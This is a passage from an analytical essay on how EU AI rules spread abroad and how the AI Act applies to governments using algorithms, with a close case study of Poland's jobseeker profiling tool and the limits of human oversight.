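| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring; labels for AI-generated content | No list of banned uses; fines of at most 30 million won, roughly €18,000 |
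| Japan | AI Promotion Act, passed May 2025 | The government can investigate harm to people's rights | No risk levels and no fines; the main aim is to encourage AI |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed June 2022 | Duties and fines for "high-impact" systems | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | A 2024 proposal had mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI | The plan relies on existing laws instead |
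| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Principles such as fairness, accountability and putting people first | No separate AI law |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework, first published January 2019 | Explainable, transparent, fair and human-centric AI | Voluntary |
| Chile | Government bill, May 2024 | Risk levels much like the EU's, including banned uses | Companies classify their own systems, without approval beforehand |

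These governments came much closer to the EU's principles than to its law. South Korea went furthest, but even its act has penalties that are very small for a large company. Canada and Australia both considered binding rules for high-risk AI, but Canada's bill lapsed and Australia moved away from the idea. Japan's government, one of the first that InTouchAI.eu set out to work with, chose a law with almost no obligations for companies.

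Similarity to EU rules does not prove EU influence, either. Singapore published its framework three months before the EU's expert group published its guidelines, so Singapore can't have copied the final text. Governments also learn from the OECD, UNESCO and each other. The bills in Canada and Chile are more likely to reflect European influence, because both came after the Commission's 2021 proposal and regulate AI by risk. But that proposal was public, so the bills' drafters could have followed it without any outreach project.

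Governments that borrow European ideas may not see themselves as joining a European project. According to the EEAS's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance* (2025), the discussion at a July 2025 meeting of EU and Latin American officials in São Paulo presented Brazil's and Chile's legislative efforts as "an exercise of national technological sovereignty". This fits the 2022 paper's case for compromise better than the single way forward presented in the slides.

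### Is there a Brussels effect in AI?

EU rules can also spread without diplomacy. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for this. Companies sometimes apply EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. They may then ask their own governments for similar rules, so that local competitors face the same costs. Governments may also copy an EU law to avoid writing their own.

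The best argument for a Brussels effect in AI comes from general-purpose models. Training one is so expensive that a company is unlikely to build a separate model for Europe. If EU law requires the company to document its training data and test for dangerous abilities, it will probably do that work once, and users elsewhere will benefit. The EU market is also too large for most developers to give up. Bjola and Kornprobst's collection describes the EU as a regulatory power that spreads its standards abroad. The risk-based bills in Canada and Chile show that other countries are taking up its ideas.

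For high-risk systems, the case is much weaker. A company that sells recruitment software can add human oversight and record-keeping for EU customers and leave them out elsewhere. Running two versions may cost much less than complying fully everywhere. Companies can also release a product late in Europe, or not at all. And since the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, companies don't yet have a legal reason to adopt them worldwide.

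So a Brussels effect is plausible for the companies that train large models, but so far unproven for most other uses of AI. In principle, outreach is more useful where the market won't spread the rules by itself, but it is also harder there, because the partner government has to want the rules for its own reasons.

### The EU changes its offer

The EU has since changed what it promotes abroad. *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025), published jointly by the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief, puts making European technology more competitive first, security second, and shaping global rules third. Human-centric AI is still included, as part of the third objective.

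The strategy proposes a "Tech Business Offer", a package of European networks, software, AI and training for partner countries. The EU would also help trusted partners set up AI Factories, centres that give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, and connect these centres to its own. It would cooperate with any country that shares a particular objective, no longer only with like-minded governments. The planned work on AI covers safety with India and Canada, innovation and AI for the public good with Japan, and regulation with Australia. The EU's AI Office already had a formal arrangement on AI safety with Singapore.

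Misuraca and Rossel had argued for joint projects rather than speeches, and much of this follows their advice. In São Paulo, officials from 21 Latin American and Caribbean countries discussed the AI Act as well as a shared supercomputing network with an initial budget of €3 million and Latam-GPT, a language model that more than 30 institutions are building with data from the region. For a country that lacks computing power, such projects are more practical help than a definition of human-centric AI.

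India could be the largest test. In a 2026 agenda, India and the EU promised to develop AI models together, share innovation hubs and support each other's start-ups. Baum and Sharma (2026), in *From Strategy to Implementation*, find that cooperation remains mostly "at the level of strategic intent". They suggest giving Indian start-ups access to European computers and testing centres in return for data or payment. Firms that build their products there would have a reason to follow EU standards, so offering this access would also spread EU rules. Amazon supports the think-tank network behind the paper and sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though the proposal to use European infrastructure doesn't obviously favour it.

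In June 2026 the Commission also signed the Pax Silica declaration, part of a US-led effort to secure supply chains for chips and AI. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents it as a source of security and business opportunities. Chips were one of the 2022 paper's main examples of technology as something at stake, and here Misuraca and Rossel anticipated EU policy well. This shift in policy also makes the "only way forward" harder to defend. The EU now seeks partners partly because it depends on others for technology. According to Baum and Sharma, more than 80% of its digital products, infrastructure and intellectual property comes from abroad.

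### How much time there is

Misuraca and Rossel wrote in 2022 that "effectively intelligent systems" might be "20 or 30 years" away. They did not define the phrase, but on any ordinary reading the estimate was far too long. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after the conference. Four years later, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

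The mistake affects their argument, because they based their advice to governments on the estimate. Since there was "a long way to go", they said, governments should build up competence, leadership and training. Those are still sensible goals, but they take years, as does Track 1.5 diplomacy, which depends on people getting to know each other and agreeing on terms. At COP27, in the same month, Misuraca called for "a sense of urgency" but also said there was still time to get human-centric AI right at the start. A shorter timetable favours agreements that governments can reach quickly, such as joint testing of new models, over slowly aligning whole legal systems.

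Misuraca does not appear to have published a new estimate in 2025 or 2026, or to have withdrawn or repeated the "only way forward" claim. His ICEGOV profile of February 2026 still describes InTouchAI.eu as promoting the EU approach "at the global level". His recent work has mostly been about the skills that public officials need to use AI, a subject he has written about since before the project began.

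## What EU AI rules mean for governments that use AI

Governments write the rules for AI and have to protect people from harmful algorithms, but they are also tempted to use such algorithms themselves because doing so saves time and money. Kuziemski and Misuraca (2020), in *AI governance in the public sector*, call this a "tragic double bind". A labour ministry that wants software to sort benefit claims, for example, has a reason to prefer weak rules for such software.

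### Three cases

Kuziemski and Misuraca studied one public service in each of three countries. They read policy documents and regulations and interviewed officials, service managers, contractors and academics, according to Université Laval's *Les effets de l’IA sur la gouvernance du secteur public*, a summary of the paper. They concluded that even a minor use of AI can become a way of controlling citizens:

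- **Immigration control in Canada.** Automated systems that help to process immigrants also help to decide who may join the political community, and they judge whole groups in doing so.
- **Employment services in Poland.** Job centres used a score to sort unemployed people into groups with different rights to help. In effect, the state ranked its citizens as good or bad investments.
- **Personalised digital services in Finland.** To suggest the right service at the right moment, the state has to bring together sensitive data about a person. A convenience can therefore become a means of centralising data. Finland's AuroraAI programme, which Leikas, Johri and colleagues (2022) describe in *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, aimed to offer services of this kind.

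The cases differ in how much harm they involve. A Polish jobseeker could lose access to training because of a score, while the danger in the Finnish case depends on what a later government does with the data. Three cases can show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is.

The paper also treats "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "automated decision-making" as synonyms, which led Kuziemski and Misuraca to mistake the Polish tool, a questionnaire with fixed scores, for AI. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) point out the error in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* and partly blame the Polish ministry's secrecy. The secrecy is only a partial excuse, because a Polish court had confirmed in 2016 that the scoring formula was public information. Others have repeated the error, including *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*,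 which still describes the tool as AI in current use, years after Poland dropped it.

### Governance of, with and by AI

Misuraca developed the double bind into three terms in *Governing algorithms*, a 2021 report for Digital Future Society, a programme based in Barcelona. Misuraca summarised them in his slides of September 2023:

- **Governance of AI** means regulating it. When an administration introduces AI, the existing checks on its power must continue to apply.
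- **Governance with AI** means that officials use AI to do their work better and stay in control of it.
- **Governance by AI** means that officials give in to AI's "superhuman" capacities and leave the decisions to it.

The distinction between governing "with" AI and governing "by" AI is the most useful part, because the same software can be used either way. An official who checks a recommendation against the file is governing with AI. It becomes governing by AI if a colleague approves every recommendation unread, because the software is then in effect deciding.

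Misuraca is less clear about when an official should defer to a machine. In his slides, he warns against surrendering to AI's superhuman capacities, then recommends "enabling" its superhuman power "in a positive manner". The question matters more as AI improves, because a clerk who overrules a more accurate system makes the service worse.

The report also drew five lessons for governments:

1. Beware of techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can solve almost any problem.
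2. Be suspicious of ethical shortcuts, because a carelessly introduced system can violate privacy.
3. Judge AI by its public value, meaning whether it helps with a problem that government has to solve.
4. Be ready for disruption, both to procedures and to how staff think about their work.
5. Design new models of governance for services, data and algorithmic decisions.

The first three could stop a bad project. A ministry that took the third seriously would ask whether it lacked information about jobseekers or money to help them. Software can only supply the information. The last two are too general to settle a particular decision.

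### How much AI governments use

For a 2020 Joint Research Centre report, Misuraca and Colin van Noordt also collected 230 cases of governments using AI in the EU, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They sorted the systems by function (perceiving, reasoning or acting). Use varied widely and its public value was unclear. In his slides, Misuraca complains of "ever-piloting", in which projects never become a normal part of a service, and of "little evidence of what works".

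The 230 cases were examples the researchers had collected, not a representative sample. Governments are more likely to publicise a promising project than a failed or secret one, so the collection can't show how common AI was or what a typical system looked like. This bias does little to weaken the finding that benefits were unclear, because a sample that favours publicised projects should make benefits easier to find.

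A newer census, Aimi and Giaccardi's *AI projects in the public sector* (2026), lists 1,765 government projects from 2018 to 2025 in more than 40 countries. Of these, 1,184 are in Europe, about five times as many as in the 2020 survey, but the difference doesn't measure growth because the two counts cover different periods and are based on different searches. Aimi and Giaccardi work at the Politecnico di Milano, Misuraca's current institution, and made the census with the Joint Research Centre, his former one. They searched news, government databases and project collections, so their list also favours publicised projects.

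The obstacles have changed less. Officials still cite scattered data, low AI literacy and uncertainty about how to use AI responsibly, according to the European Commission's *Commission steps up efforts to accelerate AI adoption in the public sector*.

### The AI Act's duties for public bodies

The table shows the main duties of a public body as a deployer, after the amendments of July 2026.

| Rule | What a public body must do | When it applies |
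|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring (Article 5) | Not score people and then treat them worse in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did | Since February 2025 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Have competent, trained people oversee each high-risk system, with the authority to overrule it | 2 December 2027 |
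| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Work out whom a high-risk system could harm, and how, before first using it | 2 December 2027 |
| Registration (Article 49) | Record its use of a high-risk system in an EU database | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Older systems (Article 111) | Make high-risk systems that it already uses comply | 2 August 2030 |

The high-risk list covers many of a state's main powers, including policing, migration and border control, the courts, and decisions about who gets benefits. A system like the Canadian one would probably count as high-risk if an EU country used it.

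Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, have to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. The assessment describes how the body will use the system, which groups it affects, what could go wrong, who oversees it and how people can complain. The body sends the results to the regulator but does not need its approval. This is a weak point, because the agency that wants the system also writes the assessment. National governments could demand more, such as an outside review. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, whereas the duties of providers are the same across the EU.

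Registration could help outsiders more, since journalists and campaigners could look up which ministry uses which system. But the entries for policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that the public can't see. Digital Policy Alert dates the registration duty from August 2026, sixteen months before the rules it depends on, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet. Providers who argue that their product poses no significant risk, even though its use is on the high-risk list, must still register it. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, reduces how much they must report.

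A ministry that already uses a high-risk system when the AI Act's rules take effect has until August 2030 to comply, ten years after Kuziemski and Misuraca's paper. Private companies can keep using an old system indefinitely without complying, unless they significantly change its design. AI in the EU's large databases for borders, visas and security has until 31 December 2030 if it is in use before August 2027, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. People who apply for asylum or a visa may therefore wait longest for the Act's protection.

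### Would the Act have covered the Polish tool?

The Polish profiling tool, which job centres used from 2014 to 2019, is a good test of these rules because researchers know exactly how it worked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur reconstructed it from the questionnaire, internal documents and interviews with people who had built it:

1. The software took the answers to eight questions, such as age and education, from its own records. A caseworker asked the jobseeker another sixteen and chose from fixed lists of answers.
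2. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points. More points meant that the person seemed harder to employ.
3. The software combined the points into two totals, one for distance from the labour market and one for readiness to work. It multiplied them by set coefficients and compared the result with fixed limits.
4. It then recommended one of three profiles. The caseworker could choose a different one but had to justify doing so.

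People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, while those in profile III could get almost none. The ministry had tuned the formula so that about 60% of unemployed people would land in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and it later quietly changed the targets to 70% and 15%. It did no statistical analysis of what jobseekers needed. A third of jobseekers ended up in profile III, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The questionnaire also treated willingness to work without a contract as a good sign, although Polish law requires a written one.

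Even so, the Polish tool was almost certainly not an AI system under the Act. The definition covers systems that "infer" from their input how to produce a result, and one of the Act's explanatory recitals excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. People chose every question, score and limit in the tool. A statistician adjusted the formula using data from a trial, which looks a little like training a model, but the adjustment was made to fit a quota that officials had already chosen, and the finished software only did arithmetic.

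None of the duties in the table would therefore have applied, including the ban on social scoring. The Act applies only if the software's technique makes it count as AI. How strict the rules are then depends on the software's purpose. Marchetti (2026) notes in *European Union* that the Act doesn't define automated administrative decisions. Canada's directive on automated decision-making is broader, since it also covers rule-based systems. According to Moje Państwo, a Polish civic organisation, Canadian agencies fill in a questionnaire to determine how much influence a system has.

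This gap is serious because the harm in Poland came from secret criteria and a hidden quota, neither of which requires AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed money back from welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income, didn't require AI either. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* cites that scandal as one reason for lawyers' concern. The gap also gives agencies an incentive to replace machine-learning models with cruder points systems, since doing so can let them avoid the Act's duties.

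If Poland had instead trained a model on the records of past jobseekers, the tool would probably have been high-risk, because it controlled access to public assistance. The exception for systems without significant risk would not have applied, since it excludes any system that profiles people. Job centres would have had to assess the harm to jobseekers and register their use of the tool, but the Act would not have forced the ministry to publish the formula. The social scoring ban would also have been hard to apply. Because both the data and the consequences concerned employment, a court would have had to find the treatment disproportionate.

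### What human oversight is worth

The Polish tool was formally a case of governance with an algorithm, because it only made recommendations and caseworkers made the final decision. But caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, so in practice it came close to governance by an algorithm.

A low correction rate doesn't prove by itself that oversight failed. If a tool is right 97 times out of 100, a careful official will rarely overrule it. In Poland, though, there was no reason to expect such accuracy, because the ministry had designed the profiles around a quota.

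*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that caseworkers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to contradict it, partly because of the policy itself and the way their offices worked. Some got around the algorithm by changing what they entered. The 4% therefore understates their influence, but such workarounds are a poor form of oversight because nobody can review them, and a jobseeker's treatment depends on which clerk is on duty. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the factors that shape oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

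The AI Act deals best with the last two. Overseers must have the right skills, and providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand them and notice when they are relying too much on the output. The Act does much less about heavy caseloads, or about rules that make officials explain their decisions only when they disagree with the system. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly finds that neither the Act nor EU data protection law does enough about the quality of oversight. An agency could check this quality directly by adding wrong recommendations to the caseload and counting how many its staff catch.

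### Training, procurement and testing

Misuraca's main remedy is to train civil servants. In his slides, he calls for "functional specialists" who combine design, public management and data science. He also calls for better procurement, so that agencies know what they are buying, and for regulatory sandboxes, where developers test a system in a controlled setting under a regulator's supervision.

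The AI4GOV master's was his first attempt to produce such specialists. It taught AI techniques, policy and service design through public-sector cases. Its €20 million successor, AI4Gov-X, runs from February 2025 to January 2029, according to the University for Continuing Education Krems, one of its partners. It aims to train more than 800 master's students and reach over 2,200 professionals (IE University, *Taking a Leading Role in the AI4Gov-X European Consortium*). The budget works out at around €6,700 per person, though it also pays for online platforms. At a week-long summer school in Krems, participants build prototypes to solve problems from their own work.

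His recent publications are mostly about this programme. *Institutional, pedagogical and strategic landscape of AI4Gov-X* (Misuraca, Nicolosi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 36 partner institutions. The survey found too few courses that combine law, ethics and technology, too little practical training for working civil servants, and better provision in western than in eastern Europe. As project partners, the institutions had an interest in finding a need for the programme, but the gaps are specific enough to be useful. *Developing Competences for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Misuraca, Medaglia and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for working out which skills each role requires. Misuraca and Rossel's guide for policymakers and regulators is forthcoming with UNESCO.

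These remedies would have done little about the Polish tool:

- **Procurement.** The ministry developed the questionnaire and formula itself, so there was no supplier to question.
- **Testing.** It tried out the questionnaire in 24 job centres before the launch, and used the trial data to fit the formula to its quota.
- **Skills.** Experienced officials and caseworkers designed the questions. Some of them thought the law on unemployment was bad and wanted the algorithm to get around it. A course in data science could have improved their statistics, but would not have changed their aim.

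Pressure from outside the government ended the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a watchdog organisation, obtained the formula through the courts. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out in a statute, not a ministerial regulation, which personal data the tool could use. The government withdrew the tool the next year. According to Université Laval, Kuziemski and Misuraca stressed the role of civil society and universities in examining a system's aims, purchase and use. In the remedies he later proposed, Misuraca gave such outside scrutiny much less weight than training.

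Training is still worth paying for, because someone has to write the impact assessments and recognise when a supplier is exaggerating, and regulators need skilled staff too. It has mattered more since July 2026, when the EU weakened the AI literacy duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support the development of that knowledge.

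But trained officials can't make a ministry obey the law, and the double bind arises again when the state has to enforce the rules against itself. Italy, for instance, is giving the main supervisory roles to two government agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-tech rules*. The AI Act also lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine public bodies. Even where fines are allowed, fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another. Public registers and the right to go to court therefore matter more when governments use AI than when private companies do.

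Others worry that the rules will delay useful services. The EU partly accepts this, and in the July 2026 amendments it describes the burden of complying as "heavier than expected". The burden is small for simple tools. A town hall chatbot that gives opening hours, for example, has to meet little more than the transparency duty. But for a system that decides on benefits, it takes time to carry out an impact assessment and put trained overseers in place, so claimants may have to wait longer before the service gets faster. That delay is reasonable because a wrong refusal can leave someone without an income.

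Regulatory sandboxes could reduce the delay. The amendments allow the EU's AI Office to run one for some systems and let providers test more kinds of high-risk AI in real conditions. If regulators used these tests to measure how often caseworkers catch mistakes, they would learn before a system is launched whether human oversight works.
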